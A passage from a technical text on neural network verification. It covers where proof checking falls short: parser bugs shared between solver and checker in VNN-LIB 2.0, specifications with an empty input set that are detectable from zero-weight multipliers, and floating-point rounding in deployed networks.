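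If the solver and the checker share a parser that misreads a weight, both work on the same wrong network, and the check can miss the error. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB comes with parsers for several programming languages, which should reduce disagreements between tools, but a bug in one parser could affect every tool that uses it. A checker with its own parser gives better protection against such bugs.

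Proof checking also doesn't detect a mistake in the specification. With the swapped bounds from the earlier example, x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ −1, adding x1 − 1 ≥ 0 and −1 − x1 ≥ 0 gives −2 ≥ 0, so a single leaf proves the query UNSAT, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The multipliers offer a clue, because the output condition, that B reaches A, has weight 0. If a proof never uses the output condition, directly or in a lemma, the input set must be empty.

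Finally, the proof applies to the real-valued network. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier for the deployed network will have to make strong assumptions about the environment it runs in, because covering every environment would take too much computation. If the program always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation could follow them exactly, including the precision and rounding of each step. A proof checker would have to apply the same rounding rules.
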